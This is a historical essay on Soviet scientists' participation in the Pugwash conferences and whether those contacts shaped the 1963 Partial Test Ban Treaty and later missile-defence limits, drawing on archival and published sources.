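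Topchiev led the delegation. He had trained as an organic chemist but by then was mostly an administrator. He had joined the party in 1932, served as deputy minister for higher education after the war, and become the Academy's chief scientific secretary. He was also careful. Russell met him in Wales in October 1956, two days after the Hungarian uprising began, and asked what he made of it. Topchiev replied that he had no Soviet newspapers to hand and that the English ones contradicted each other.

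The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Soviet Presence in the UN Secretariat* (1985) gives an idea of how the Soviet state vetted citizens for work abroad. The KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, investigated each candidate for a United Nations post, and a Central Committee department then screened the file. Once abroad, employees had to report every contact with a foreigner, so they avoided meeting Western friends in the UN's coffee shops. Pugwash delegates, who were away for a week or so rather than for years, may have faced looser controls.

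### Twelve pages of instructions

Soviet delegates to the second Pugwash conference, at Lac Beauport in 1958, received twelve pages of directives. Their main task was to mobilise scientists against nuclear weapons and tests. They had to open with a statement that linked the new Soviet satellites to a choice between peaceful coexistence and nuclear war. If radiation came up, they were to blame only weapons and maintain that nuclear power plants posed no danger.

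Later directives reflected the Soviet Union's immediate diplomatic aims. At the Austrian conference of September 1958, delegates had to get their colleagues to condemn American and British military action in the Middle East, and to advertise Soviet scientific achievements. In 1959 they had to demand an immediate end to all nuclear tests and dismiss Western doubts about detecting explosions underground or at high altitude, a serious technical question that Western scientists had come to discuss.

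The party also used the conferences at home. In August 1957 the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, pointed out that scientists' opposition to nuclear testing could strengthen the Soviet case, and the Central Committee ordered a press campaign. By 13 August, 198 scientists had signed a statement that praised Pugwash and backed a Soviet proposal for a test halt without inspection. Three days later Topchiev and Skobeltsyn published near-identical articles in the two main newspapers. In September more than 2,000 scientists and scholars met in Moscow to declare their agreement with the government.

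Topchiev opened the 1958 Austrian conference by reading a telegram from Khrushchev, and some Western participants took it as proof that the Soviet scientists merely repeated official positions. According to Topchiev's report to the Academy, his delegation persuaded them that the telegram showed how much influence scientists had on the government.

Soviet delegates' reports need careful reading, because the delegates had to show that they had obeyed their orders. Topchiev described the Pugwash conference declaration issued in Vienna as a major Soviet success against strong opposition, although it had developed from a text by an American, Rabinowitch. After the 1960 Moscow conference, the participants said publicly that their discussions had been cordial, but the Soviet delegation's internal report described arguments with the Americans from the beginning and named Doty as one of those who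 had provoked them.

### Pavlichenko and the interpreters

Pavlichenko was assistant chief scientific secretary of the Academy's Presidium in 1957, according to the Russian science news site Scientific Russia. Lüscher writes that Pavlichenko was also monitoring the meeting for the KGB, citing two earlier historians, Bernd Kubbig and Lawrence Wittner, rather than KGB documents. Elsewhere Lüscher calls him an informant, which leaves it unclear whether Pavlichenko was a career KGB officer or an Academy official who reported to one.

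The historians are probably right, but the public record of Pavlichenko's work fits either job. Besides translating, he co-wrote popular Soviet books about Pugwash, and by 1962 he was helping to plan a joint study group with Doty and the Harvard political scientist Henry Kissinger. He was still dealing with Pugwash in 1986.

The Soviet participants had other minders too. Spencer (2007), in *Pugwash and the Bomb*, writes that an "interpreter" always accompanied them, openly monitored what they said and sometimes changed it. Spencer, a Canadian sociologist and Pugwash member, adds that this did not intimidate everyone. Rotblat told her that the physicists Lev Artsimovich, Andrei Sakharov and Pyotr Kapitsa spoke their minds especially boldly.

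Even the loyal delegates relaxed in small groups. At Cambridge in 1962, General Nikolai Talensky, a Soviet military writer, was complaining about foreign bases and asked how the West would feel if Moscow let Chinese troops onto territory it controlled. Donald Brennan, an American strategist at the Hudson Institute, replied that the West could face the prospect at least as calmly as the Soviet Union could. Brennan (1963) recalls in *Personal Notes on the "Pugwash" Conferences on Science & World Affairs* that every Russian at the table grinned, including Talensky, although Soviet officials did not yet discuss the quarrel with Beijing in official speeches.

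### Those who travelled and those who stayed

| Scientist | Position | Contact through Pugwash |
|---|---|---|
| Aleksandr Topchiev | Vice-president of the Academy | Led the Soviet group from 1957 until he died in December 1962 |
| Vasily Emelyanov | Head of the state atomic energy committee until about 1961 | Joined the delegation in Moscow in 1960; travelled to England in 1962 |
| Lev Artsimovich | Leader of Soviet fusion research | First attended in 1962 |
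| Mikhail Millionshchikov | Physicist; vice-president of the Academy | Led the Soviet group from 1964; later changed his mind about missile defence |
| Pyotr Kapitsa | Director of the Institute of Physical Problems | One meeting in the first decade; active later |
| Andrei Sakharov | Hydrogen bomb designer, later a dissident | Letters only until 1986 |
| Yuli Khariton | Scientific head of Arzamas-16 | None known |

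The state had different reasons for keeping the last three at home. Khariton earned his doctorate at Cambridge in the 1920s, but he ran the main Soviet weapons laboratory from 1946, and the government kept his work secret for decades. No Western government would have sent someone in his position to a private disarmament conference either.

Kapitsa knew few weapons secrets. He had sat on the committee for the Soviet bomb, but he could not work with its chairman, Stalin's security chief Lavrenty Beria, and wrote to Stalin to complain. Stalin dismissed him, and Kapitsa spent almost ten years at his country house. Even after Beria's death, he could travel only to socialist countries. He met the Pugwash participants in Moscow in 1960 and first returned to the West in the year after Khrushchev fell in October 1964.

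Sakharov knew weapons secrets and also criticised the government. Spencer argues that his isolation deprived him of foreign friends and of the chance to see how his own colleagues behaved among foreigners. He had known Artsimovich since at least 1951, and Artsimovich had praised his 1968 essay on peace and intellectual freedom, but Sakharov does not seem to have realised that Artsimovich was a possible ally against missile defences. Sakharov could not attend Pugwash until Mikhail Gorbachev released him from internal exile in 1986.

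Brennan lists eighteen Soviet participants and four observers at Cambridge in 1962. They included the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev and the physicists Igor Tamm and Nikolai Bogolyubov, who had worked at Arzamas-16 in the early 1950s and then returned to academic life. Like the Americans, most of the Soviet visitors with nuclear weapons experience had left the work or advised on it from another post. Sakharov, who did not attend, was much closer to a Soviet equivalent of Teller than Artsimovich was, though Brennan had heard a guess that it was Artsimovich.

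The state could make exceptions when it had a strong reason and enough control. Kurchatov still headed the Soviet nuclear programme when he lectured at Harwell in 1956, and he had come to Britain with Khrushchev. Chinese authorities have discouraged some leading AI researchers from visiting the United States and now face a similar choice.

### The Senate's case

The US Senate's Internal Security Subcommittee was already investigating scientists who opposed nuclear tests. In June 1960 it ordered Linus Pauling, who had attended the Lac Beauport conference, to name the people who had helped him circulate a petition against testing. More than 11,000 scientists from 49 countries had signed the petition. FAS's *Arms Control Debate Highlights UN General Assembly* (1960) records that Pauling appeared for four hours on 11 October and refused to name them.

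The subcommittee's staff then wrote a 139-page analysis of Pugwash, and the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reprinted the analysis's fifteen conclusions in a newsletter. In some of them, the staff complained that a leading French communist had helped to start the conferences, that several sponsors were hostile to the United States, and that Eaton, who had paid for the meetings, openly sympathised with Soviet policy.

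The staff argued mainly that the contest was unequal. In their account, the Soviet delegates were disciplined party members with political, diplomatic and military experience, chosen by an Academy that took orders from the party. The Americans came as individuals and did not understand how that system worked. The staff said the Soviet side exploited the scientists' wish for international co-operation and pressed for unanimous statements so that American participants would put loyalty to the group above their duty to their own government. They conceded that this might not apply to the 1960 Moscow conference.

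The staff believed that all this served a propaganda campaign to discredit American nuclear policy, put pressure on Washington and weaken American scientists' will to resist. Moscow flattered some of these scientists with honours, and the communist press always reported the meetings favourably. The conferences also opened the door to delegations from communist countries that the United States did not recognise. The staff objected, too, that the full proceedings had gone to Khrushchev but never to the public. This objection was weaker, since Eaton's office had also mailed them to other heads of government.

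Senator Thomas Dodd, who led the attack, called the conferences "communist conclaves". In the 1963 hearings on the test ban treaty, conservative senators accused Soviet scientists of lying to Wiesner in Moscow in 1960 while their country planned new tests. The Soviet Union did resume testing in September 1961, but that does not show that the scientists Wiesner met knew it would. The Senate Internal Security Subcommittee's *Pugwash Conferences Revisited* (1964) updated the staff's case.

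Rubinson, in his chapter for Kraft and Sachse, treats the original staff analysis as a smear and notes that it drew on friendly coverage in left-wing papers such as the *Daily Worker*. But the Soviet archives support much of the analysis, showing that the party approved the delegates, gave them a line to argue and used the results as propaganda. The analysis was less accurate about the Americans. Wiesner and Doty were experienced government advisers, and the Americans at Cambridge in 1962 included Kissinger and the physicist Isidor Rabi, who had advised Eisenhower.

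### Were any secrets lost?

The fifteen conclusions are about propaganda and political influence, and none identifies a secret that an American gave away at Pugwash. Lüscher quotes directives on what to say about tests, satellites and the Middle East, but none that ordered delegates to collect classified information. This is only partly reassuring, because any such orders would probably have come from the KGB rather than the Academy, and would be in different files.

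Intelligence services also want to know things that no law protects, such as which American advisers the president listens to, or which ones disagree. A week of meals and excursions was a good chance to find out, and the Americans used it too. Brennan's notes, which he wrote for a small circle in the United States, are full of such observations. He reported Talensky's remark that the Soviet Union now had many mobile weapons, which are hard to destroy in a surprise attack, but warned that the general might have said this so that someone like Brennan would pass it on.

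Another of Brennan's conversations came close to secret matters. Talensky had mentioned that a division commander on the verge of defeat might use his nuclear weapons without permission. Brennan asked him about fitting the weapons with combination locks that only a distant headquarters could open. Talensky and Emelyanov responded so vaguely that Brennan thought the idea was new to them, which suggested that Soviet weapons had no such locks. Artsimovich studied a sketch for less than a minute and pointed out that the headquarters would become a tempting target. Neither he nor Brennan raised the question of whether Western forces used such locks.

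### The organisers' replies

The American organisers had already answered the charge about Eaton in their public letter of September 1960. They pointed out that the organising committee, which by then had three American, three British and three Soviet members, had raised most of the money for the first Austrian conference from other sources. It had accepted only secretarial help from Eaton for the second, and had declined even that for the Moscow conference.

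They found the propaganda charge harder to answer. After the State Department complained about the 1964 conference in Czechoslovakia, Bentley Glass, who had signed the letter about Eaton, denied that the Russians had cleverly twisted American opinion about the shared NATO nuclear force. He thought the government was overestimating American support for the plan. Frank Long, a Cornell chemist, admitted that the statement was rather hard on the American position but did not think this was serious. Alvin Weinberg of Oak Ridge took the complaint more seriously, reminding Feld that at one conference the Russians had "relentlessly and skillfully presented their viewpoint and insisted on their wording".

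At Venice in 1965, Feld deliberately argued more of the official American line than he otherwise would have, because he thought Washington was treating the conference as a test. He also wanted Soviet colleagues to consider the trouble that one-sided statements caused Americans when they went home. The State Department still found the results too critical of the United States.

According to Rubinson, the American group never fully answered the charge and tended to suggest that Soviet propaganda did not matter much. Its members spent more time discussing the opposite accusation, that the US government and the CIA controlled them. Eaton made a version of this accusation in 1966, complaining that militant anti-communists, some with CIA connections, had gained influence over the conferences.

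### A route to Khrushchev

Weisskopf agreed with the critics that Soviet delegates always represented their government. But he thought this made them worth meeting, because they were close to the people who decided policy in Moscow. An independent Soviet professor might have spoken more frankly but could not have taken a proposal to the Soviet leadership.

The archives show that Topchiev could take a proposal to the top leadership. In June 1958 he brought Khrushchev Szilard's plan for a private Soviet–American meeting, with the support of Kurchatov and Efim Slavsky, the minister in charge of the nuclear programme. They attached a memorandum that called for easier relations on issues from troop cuts to trade. On 17 June the Presidium told them to prepare the visit. The meeting did not take place that summer, but the two sides held one after the Moscow conference of 1960, and it led to the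 Study Group.

Topchiev also chose how to present Western scientists' ideas to the Soviet leadership. In September 1959 Szilard sent Khrushchev a paper that accepted nuclear deterrence and discussed which cities each side might destroy in return for its own losses. Topchiev passed it to the Central Committee but described it as a "cynical price list". He advised against printing it in the Soviet press because the editors would have to add sharp criticism, which might offend Szilard, a useful contact. Khrushchev did not reply to Szilard.

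Soviet participants' access to the leadership did not guarantee them influence over it. Ten days after the Austrian conference of September 1958 closed, Khrushchev ended the halt to nuclear tests that he had announced in March. In 1962 Talensky, Topchiev and Pavlichenko all seemed to want a joint journal on arms control, but after months of discussion they had to tell their Western colleagues that a Russian edition could not circulate freely in the Soviet Union. Brennan guessed that officials had realised they could not veto the Western articles.

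It is also hard to trace what happened to an idea after a delegate took it home. Artsimovich pocketed Brennan's sketch of the lock, and Brennan was sure that he would take the idea back to Moscow, but there is no record of what Artsimovich did with it. There is slightly more evidence on missile defence. Timerbaev (2023), in *On Libya Antimissile defense*, recalls that in early 1964 influential Americans began proposing to Soviet diplomats, and to well-known scholars who took part in Pugwash, that both countries give up such systems. Timerbaev, then a Soviet diplomat, had orders from a superior to collect all these messages, so what Americans told the scientists reached at least the foreign ministry's files.

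Pavlichenko himself became one of the better-connected contacts. In September 1986 he visited Martin Kaplan at the Pugwash office in Geneva to discuss a trip to Moscow by Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist. In a letter to Meselson that day, Kaplan (1986) wrote that Pavlichenko said he and a colleague named Chervov had arranged the trip through separate channels "at very high levels". The two had also supported Meselson's request to visit Sverdlovsk, the site of a suspicious anthrax outbreak in 1979, but the authorities apparently wanted to proceed in stages.

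## Did the contacts help to bring about the 1963 test ban?

At a Pugwash conference in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed monitoring underground nuclear tests with sealed, unmanned seismic stations. Khrushchev took up the idea on 28 September, when he offered Kennedy a few such stations on Soviet soil. But the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed in August 1963, does not mention seismic stations. It bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. The scientists had argued most about underground tests, so their contribution to the treaty is not obvious.

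### Earthquake or explosion

If a bomb explodes deep enough underground, no radioactive debris escapes, and a distant observer can detect only the shaking of the ground, which earthquakes also cause. Richards and Zavales (1996) explain in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* that the experts of the late 1950s accepted only one way to tell the two apart. It relied on the direction in which the ground first moves when the P-wave, the fastest seismic wave, arrives. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so the ground should first move up at every station, whereas in an earthquake it first moves down at some stations.

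This worked for strong signals. When the signal was weak, background noise hid the direction of the first movement. Small earthquakes are also much more common than large ones, so a government that wanted to catch small tests would detect many events it could not identify. The West wanted to send inspectors to the sites of those events, but the Soviet government thought the inspectors would be spies. In July 1962 Llewellyn Thompson, then US ambassador in Moscow, described Khrushchev as obsessed with the idea that the Americans wanted to locate his missiles. In his telegram, which appears in the State Department Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, Thompson predicted that Khrushchev would accept one or two inspections a year at most, and probably none.

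### The experts in Geneva

Eisenhower wanted scientists to work out a monitoring system before the diplomats negotiated. Khrushchev objected that a test ban was a political question, but in May 1958 he agreed to technical talks. Eisenhower had called such technical studies "necessary preliminaries" to carrying out political decisions. The Soviet side took this to mean that a treaty would follow, while the Americans wanted to find out whether one was possible.

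The Conference of Experts met in Geneva that summer. Because these were official talks, governments could send people who knew secrets, including serving weapons scientists. Kai-Henrik Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* shows that Washington picked its three delegates to balance opinion at home. Ernest Lawrence, who had founded Livermore with Teller's support, opposed a test ban. Robert Bacher, a veteran of wartime Los Alamos, moderately favoured one, and the chairman, James Fisk, counted as neutral. Lawrence fell ill during the conference and died soon after going home. About a dozen physicists and seismologists advised the delegates, and Harold Brown of Livermore helped draw up the American plan. William Penney, who had led the design of Britain's bomb, headed the British team, and France and Canada also sent experts.

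The geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov led the Soviet delegation, with colleagues from Poland, Czechoslovakia and Romania. A senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin, accompanied him. The State Department sent only three fairly junior observers, because the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, did not expect the scientists to need political guidance.

In thirty sessions the experts had little trouble with tests in the air or the ocean, which sound waves, radio signals or debris would give away. Underground tests were much harder. The experts had data from exactly one, a 1.7-kiloton explosion called Rainier that the United States had set off in Nevada in September 1957. (A kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about fifteen.)

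Fedorov proposed 100 to 110 control posts and thought existing earthquake stations would be enough for underground tests. The Western experts replied that a host country could switch a few wires at a station to make an upward movement look like a downward one. Brown and a colleague from the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, calculated that identifying 90 per cent of events down to one kiloton would take about 650 stations. Fedorov indicated that Moscow would never accept that many.

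Penney found the compromise, a network of 160 to 170 posts on land, each with about ten seismometers, and ten ships. He believed it would identify 90 per cent of events equivalent to five kilotons or more. The Soviet experts thought about twenty events a year would remain unidentified, and the Americans said about a hundred. Inspectors would have to search forty to eighty square miles for each one, according to *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*, published in Air & Space Forces Magazine that December.

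The conference recommended Penney's network but did not settle who would order an inspection. The West wanted every suspicious event to trigger one, while the Soviet Union wanted a commission to decide case by case, with a veto for each member. Even so, Rabinowitch, the Pugwash co-founder, hoped that scientists from all countries would now find a common language for such problems.

### How the agreement came apart

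In October 1958, just before the diplomats began negotiating, the United States set off several underground explosions as part of a test series called Hardtack II. Measurements from these suggested that a bomb of a given size produced a weaker signal than the experts had assumed. In January 1959 the chief American negotiator, James Wadsworth, told Tsarapkin that Penney's network would reliably identify only explosions of about twenty kilotons or more, rather than five. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would look like five-kiloton explosions, whereas the Geneva experts had put the number at twenty to a hundred.

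Albert Latter and other physicists at RAND then worked out, at Teller's suggestion, how a country might muffle a test by setting off the bomb in a big hole. The blast normally deforms the surrounding rock permanently. In a large enough cavity the rock would only flex and spring back, and the seismic signal might be up to 300 times weaker, so a 300-kiloton explosion could pass for one kiloton. An American panel soon decided that a tenfold reduction was more likely, but even this would seriously weaken the network.

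The Soviet side refused to discuss the new data for most of 1959, then sent its seismologists to Geneva in November for a second technical meeting. Barth's account of it is rather discouraging for anyone who shared Rabinowitch's hope. The two teams looked at the same explosions and fitted different formulas for the seismic magnitude *M* of a test with a yield of *Y* kilotons:

- American: *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*
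- Soviet: *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*

The Soviet and American formulas give the same magnitude for a test of about 45 kilotons. For any smaller test, the Soviet formula gives a stronger signal. For one kiloton, it gives magnitude 4.2 and the American formula gives 3.65. This small difference in magnitude went with a large difference in the estimated number of earthquakes a year at least as strong as a one-kiloton test. The Americans calculated 25,000, and the Soviet team's final figure was 3,000.

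The difference came partly from which measurements each team kept. Yuri Riznichenko, a Soviet seismologist, left out stations roughly 1,100 to 2,500 kilometres from the explosion because the Earth's structure weakens waves at those distances. Romney insisted on using all the readings. The American statistician John Tukey added that most statisticians would find the Soviet procedure very peculiar. Riznichenko had a point about the weakened waves, but leaving out those readings also tended to raise his estimate of the magnitude, which was convenient for the Soviet side.

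Hans Bethe, the Los Alamos adviser who wanted a test ban, helped Latter present the cavity theory. Bethe recalled that the Russians seemed stunned, because it implied that they might cheat on a massive scale. Fedorov asked whether Latter had come to help end testing or to keep it from ending. Richards and Zavales write that the Soviet scientists eventually accepted the theory but doubted that anyone could put it into practice.

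Barth found that every scientist's position matched his nationality, although the Americans disagreed among themselves about a ban. He found no evidence that either side was arguing in bad faith. The data were uncertain enough for honest people to reach the conclusion that suited their government. The delegations could not agree on a joint statement, and each attached its own views to the report.

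Later research came closer to the Soviet estimates. Romney had expected 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China that could be mistaken for explosions, but by the early 1970s seismologists put the number at about zero. The big hole also proved hard to dig. By 1965 an American project to build a cavity for a 0.1-kiloton explosion had spent more than its planned $3.2 million without starting on the cavity itself.

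Eisenhower did not have this information in April 1959, and he offered a smaller treaty covering only the atmosphere and the oceans. Khrushchev refused it because it would let the Americans go on testing underground.

### The black boxes

For the next three years the negotiators argued over control posts and inspections. The Soviet Union broke an informal halt to testing in September 1961, and the United States followed. In August 1962 the Western governments presented two draft treaties, one for a complete ban with inspections and one for a partial ban without them. The Soviet Union rejected both. The official conference went into recess on 7 September, the day the Pugwash meeting in London closed.

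At that meeting, which began a few days after the one at Cambridge, three American and three Soviet scientists had signed a statement proposing what newspapers soon called "black boxes". As FAS described the plan, unmanned stations with sealed recording equipment would stand in the main earthquake areas, under some form of outside supervision. The seals would make it harder to switch the wires, and Moscow would not have to accept foreign staff.

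An American government panel had already recommended unmanned stations in March 1959, but now Soviet scientists had signed a proposal for them. These delegates travelled with written instructions, so they probably would not have signed if they had expected it to anger Moscow.

Khrushchev's letter of 28 September, published as *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962), cited the Pugwash conference. He was willing to accept stations near the borders of the nuclear powers and two or three inside each country. He noted that "very prominent" American scientists had approved of the suggestion, and concluded that "the scientists are already in agreement".

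Kennedy discussed the letter the next day with Thompson and another former ambassador to Moscow, Charles Bohlen, and secretly taped the conversation. Naftali, Zelikow and colleagues published a transcript in *Meeting on the Soviet Union on 29 September 1962*. Thompson thought the boxes might have some value, because if they reported by radio, everyone would know when one stopped working. Bohlen doubted that any instrument could identify every event. Wiesner, who had been going to Pugwash since 1958, joined them later. Kennedy asked him to suggest replies to some of the Soviet arguments but did not tell him that Khrushchev had written.

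In his *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev* of 8 October, Kennedy called the Pugwash suggestions interesting and worth developing. But he wanted far more than two or three stations, and also a modest number of inspections.

Accounts differed on whose idea the scheme was. Khrushchev credited two British scientists, Penney and the geophysicist Edward Bullard. Kennedy had heard that it was a Soviet proposal. The argument reached the newspapers in December, when Kissinger disputed something Russell had written about the scheme. BRACERS's *Record Detail for 117635*, an entry in the catalogue of Russell's correspondence, describes a letter Rotblat wrote to the *New York Times* to set out the facts without breaking Pugwash's rules on public comment.

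By then the Soviet Union was officially proposing the boxes as a replacement for inspections. It named three sites and said international staff could help install the equipment. Macmillan was eager to use the boxes if they would bring a treaty closer, according to a November press report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive. A month later, a minister in his government was more cautious, telling Parliament that the boxes could help but could not identify every event, so some inspections would still be necessary (Hansard (1962)).

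Kennedy's main technical objection was that the sites were all outside the areas with the most earthquakes. Stations at those sites would help to detect more events, but to identify more of them as earthquakes, and so rule them out as nuclear tests, the stations had to be close to where the earthquakes happened, around Kamchatka and Tashkent.

### Two or three inspections

On 19 December Khrushchev made a larger concession, writing to Kennedy that he would accept two or three inspections a year on Soviet territory. He believed this would be enough because he understood that Arthur Dean, the American negotiator, had told Vasily Kuznetsov, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, that Washington might settle for two to four.

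Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied that there had been a misunderstanding, because Dean had assured him that he had mentioned only eight to ten inspections. This was well below the twelve to twenty that the Americans had been demanding, and Kennedy had hoped for a similar move in return. Khrushchev answered on 7 January that he considered inspections unnecessary and had made his offer only to reach an agreement, so each leader thought he had already made the difficult concession.

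| Date | Inspections a year the US asked for | Inspections a year the Soviet Union offered |
|---|---|---|
| March 1961 | 20 | 3 |
| Spring 1962 | 12 to 20 | None |
| Late 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| Early 1963 | 7 | 3 |

The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* gives the final American figure as seven. The Soviet figure was three, and the two sides never agreed on a number in between. American, British and Soviet officials held ten meetings in New York and Washington that January. The Office of the Historian records that the Soviet side even handed over a list of its 73 permanent seismic stations. But the Soviets would not accept more than three black boxes, and the Americans wanted at least seven.

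The Soviet government kept saying that American representatives had hinted at the lower number. In April 1963 Kennedy told Khrushchev that all his senior representatives denied it, and he attributed the matter to an "honest misunderstanding". Kennedy may have been right, since Kuznetsov could have heard a hint where Dean intended none, but Dean would also have had good reason to deny offering less than his government wanted. Whatever Dean said, Khrushchev had made an offer based on it, and Washington was now asking for more.

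The same thing had happened with the president's brother. Robert Kennedy met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, on 18 September and apparently mentioned halting underground tests for perhaps six months, alongside a partial ban. Ten days later Khrushchev wrote with satisfaction that the president now seemed to agree to a halt in principle, and proposed that it last five years. "We had never agreed to that, at all," Bohlen said on the tape. The president did not want any more of these private conversations for a while.

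Khrushchev read the Pugwash statement in much the same way. He treated the American signatures as a sign of official agreement, and in December Kennedy had to explain that none of the signers represented the government, had discussed the proposal with responsible officials, or was a seismologist. Kennedy's reply was fair, but Khrushchev's mistake is easy to understand, because Soviet scientists thought of their government before signing such statements, and some of the Americans who came to Pugwash meetings did advise the president.

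### The treaty without underground tests

By the spring of 1963 Kennedy faced political obstacles at home as well. Richards and Zavales judge that Congress would probably not have supported a complete ban even if the two sides had agreed on how many inspections to allow. Kennedy also wanted to win the Senate vote by comfortably more than the required two-thirds.

On 2 July Khrushchev announced that he would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. For the first time he did not also ask for a halt to underground tests. The American envoy, Averell Harriman, arrived in Moscow with instructions to try for a complete ban and settle for a partial one. His delegation included the seismologist Frank Press, who had attended the 1959 meeting. The Americans tried to arrange for Press to talk to Soviet seismologists, but their hosts said that all the seismologists were out of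 town or otherwise unavailable. The negotiations began on 15 July, and by 25 July the three governments had agreed on a text close to the Western draft of the previous August.

The treaty has no control posts or inspections, so each country monitors the others with its own instruments. This was possible because hardly anyone still doubted that instruments could detect most tests in the atmosphere and under water, as experts had largely agreed in Geneva in 1958. The clearest scientific contribution to the treaty's content therefore came from official talks between scientists with security clearances, in the undisputed part of their report.

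The weapons laboratories were divided over ratification. Teller told the Senate that the treaty would give away the country's future safety. John Foster, then Livermore's director, also urged rejection. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, supported the treaty provided the government kept up a vigorous programme of underground tests. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted the same promise, and Kennedy gave it.

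### How much credit Pugwash deserves

Khrushchev's letter is good evidence for Pugwash's supporters. A head of government cited a private conference by name and changed his position on seismic stations because of it, or at least gave it as his reason. He did this before the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, so fear of nuclear war after Cuba cannot explain the change. Wiesner's 1987 letter about his Pugwash contacts also supports their case, though it is a participant's memory from more than twenty years later.

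Other claims are weaker. In Pugwash's own newsletter, the science journalist John Maddox noted a "close correspondence" between ideas at the conferences and at the official disarmament talks in Geneva, but he was writing mainly about plans for general disarmament (Pugwash, 1964). Pugwash meetings often took up subjects from Geneva, so the ideas could have travelled in either direction. And Maddox credited the Geneva conference itself with keeping the test ban talks alive in late 1962.

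Historians have been more sceptical about Pugwash's influence in Washington. According to Rubinson's chapter in Kraft and Sachse, many officials and senators distrusted the scientists, however technical their arguments, and opponents of the treaty even used Wiesner's 1960 talks in Moscow to argue against it. Kennedy's reply on the black boxes, in which he gave the scientists' signatures almost no weight, fits this account.

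The technical approach had another drawback. If a treaty depended on identifying small explosions, anyone who found a new way to hide one could delay the treaty, and Teller's allies were good at finding such ways. Richards and Zavales argue that governments kept asking scientists to decide whether a monitoring system was good enough, which is a political question about how much risk to accept.

Fallout explains the treaty's terms better than Pugwash does. More nuclear weapons exploded in 1962 than in any other year, and scientists warned that radioactive iodine might make milk unsafe. Kennedy gave fallout as a reason for a partial ban in his private letter of 8 October. The treaty stopped the tests that spread radioactivity across borders and allowed those that mostly did not, roughly as one would expect from governments that were responding to public alarm while still developing weapons.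 Scientists helped to raise that alarm mainly through petitions and public warnings, and their closed meetings with Soviet colleagues contributed little to it.

Barth says the Cuban missile crisis made both sides serious about a test ban. Kennedy and Khrushchev's letters partly support him. On 28 October, the day Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles, the two leaders were already writing to each other about a ban, according to the Office of the Historian. In December Khrushchev called it a far simpler problem than the one they had just solved. But Kennedy had thought a partial treaty was "within striking distance" before the crisis, and negotiators still spent months afterwards stuck on inspections. The crisis seems to have made both leaders want an agreement more, without changing the terms either could accept on underground testing.

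The American, British and Soviet governments had wanted a test ban for some time. Eisenhower, Kennedy, Macmillan and Khrushchev all apparently favoured a complete ban, and in the spring of 1963 Kennedy and Macmillan told Khrushchev that a test agreement was the most hopeful area to try (*Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union*). A partial ban had been available since Eisenhower offered one in 1959. It required only a Soviet leader willing to let the Americans test underground, without black boxes or agreement among seismologists. The three governments would probably have signed much the same treaty without Pugwash.

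Pugwash had a better chance of influencing a complete ban than the partial one signed in 1963, and the black boxes briefly made a complete ban look possible in the winter of 1962 to 1963. After the attempt failed, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades. American seismologists first installed their own instruments near the main Soviet test site in 1986.

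## Did the contacts persuade the Soviet Union to limit missile defences?

American scientists probably helped convince several senior Soviet colleagues that missile defences would make the arms race worse, but it is much harder to show that these colleagues then changed Soviet policy. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which ruled out nationwide missile defences. Five years earlier, its prime minister was still defending such systems. Supporters of Pugwash often call the treaty its greatest success. Spencer knows of no independent proof that Pugwash influenced most of the agreements its Soviet leader listed in 1972, but she thinks there is "abundant evidence" that it influenced the ABM Treaty.

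### Why a defence could be dangerous

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM), or interceptor, is designed to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. The Soviet Union first shot down a missile in a test in 1961 and then began to build a defence around Moscow. The Soviet diplomat Timerbaev describes his leaders as holding the "naively simple" view that defence was good and offence was evil.

American critics made two arguments against missile defences. The first was that defences prompt the other side to build more missiles, because a country that relies on the threat of retaliation needs to know that enough of its warheads will reach their targets. Both countries then spend a great deal of money and neither is safer. The second was that defences reward striking first. A defence that would fail against a full attack might stop the few missiles that survived a surprise attack. In a crisis, each government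 might then worry that the other was about to strike, and decide to attack first.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a country has 100 interceptors, each aimed at a different warhead and each with a 70 per cent chance of stopping it.

| Situation | Warheads fired at the country | Stopped | Getting through |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| 100 interceptors | 200 | 70 | 130 |
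| The enemy adds 70 warheads | 270 | 70 | 200 |
| The country strikes first, with no defence | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| The country strikes first, with 100 interceptors | 80 | 56 | 24 |

With 70 more warheads, the enemy could get as many through as before the defence was built. It could add them without building new missiles, by putting three warheads instead of one on 35 of its existing ones. But if the defended country strikes first and destroys 120 of the enemy's 200 warheads on the ground, only 24 of the remaining 80 get through. Using the 20 spare interceptors for second shots would reduce that to about 20. Even 20 nuclear explosions would be a catastrophe, but a leader who already believed war was certain might strike first to suffer 20 rather than 130.

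The argument about striking first depends heavily on the size of the forces. In 1967 Doty put the American total at about 2,200 missiles and bombers. If a surprise attack destroyed 60 per cent of them, as in the example, 880 would remain. If each of those delivered one warhead, 810 warheads would get past the same 100 interceptors. Cleveland (1967), the American ambassador to NATO, told the allies that ABMs on both sides should not tempt anyone to strike first. The Defense Department had calculated many possible nuclear exchanges and found none in which either country could be confident of escaping significant casualties. The American government thus accepted that defences would feed the arms race but largely rejected the idea that they would cause a war.

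Wiesner answered that defences would matter more as the two sides disarmed. He wanted each country to keep a minimum deterrent, which he had once imagined as 100 to 200 rockets, and he thought ABMs would be extremely unsettling at that level. But he thought that if both countries gave up all their missiles, a defence might be useful against a few that somebody had hidden. So the worry about first strikes applied more to the smaller forces the scientists hoped for than to the huge existing ones.

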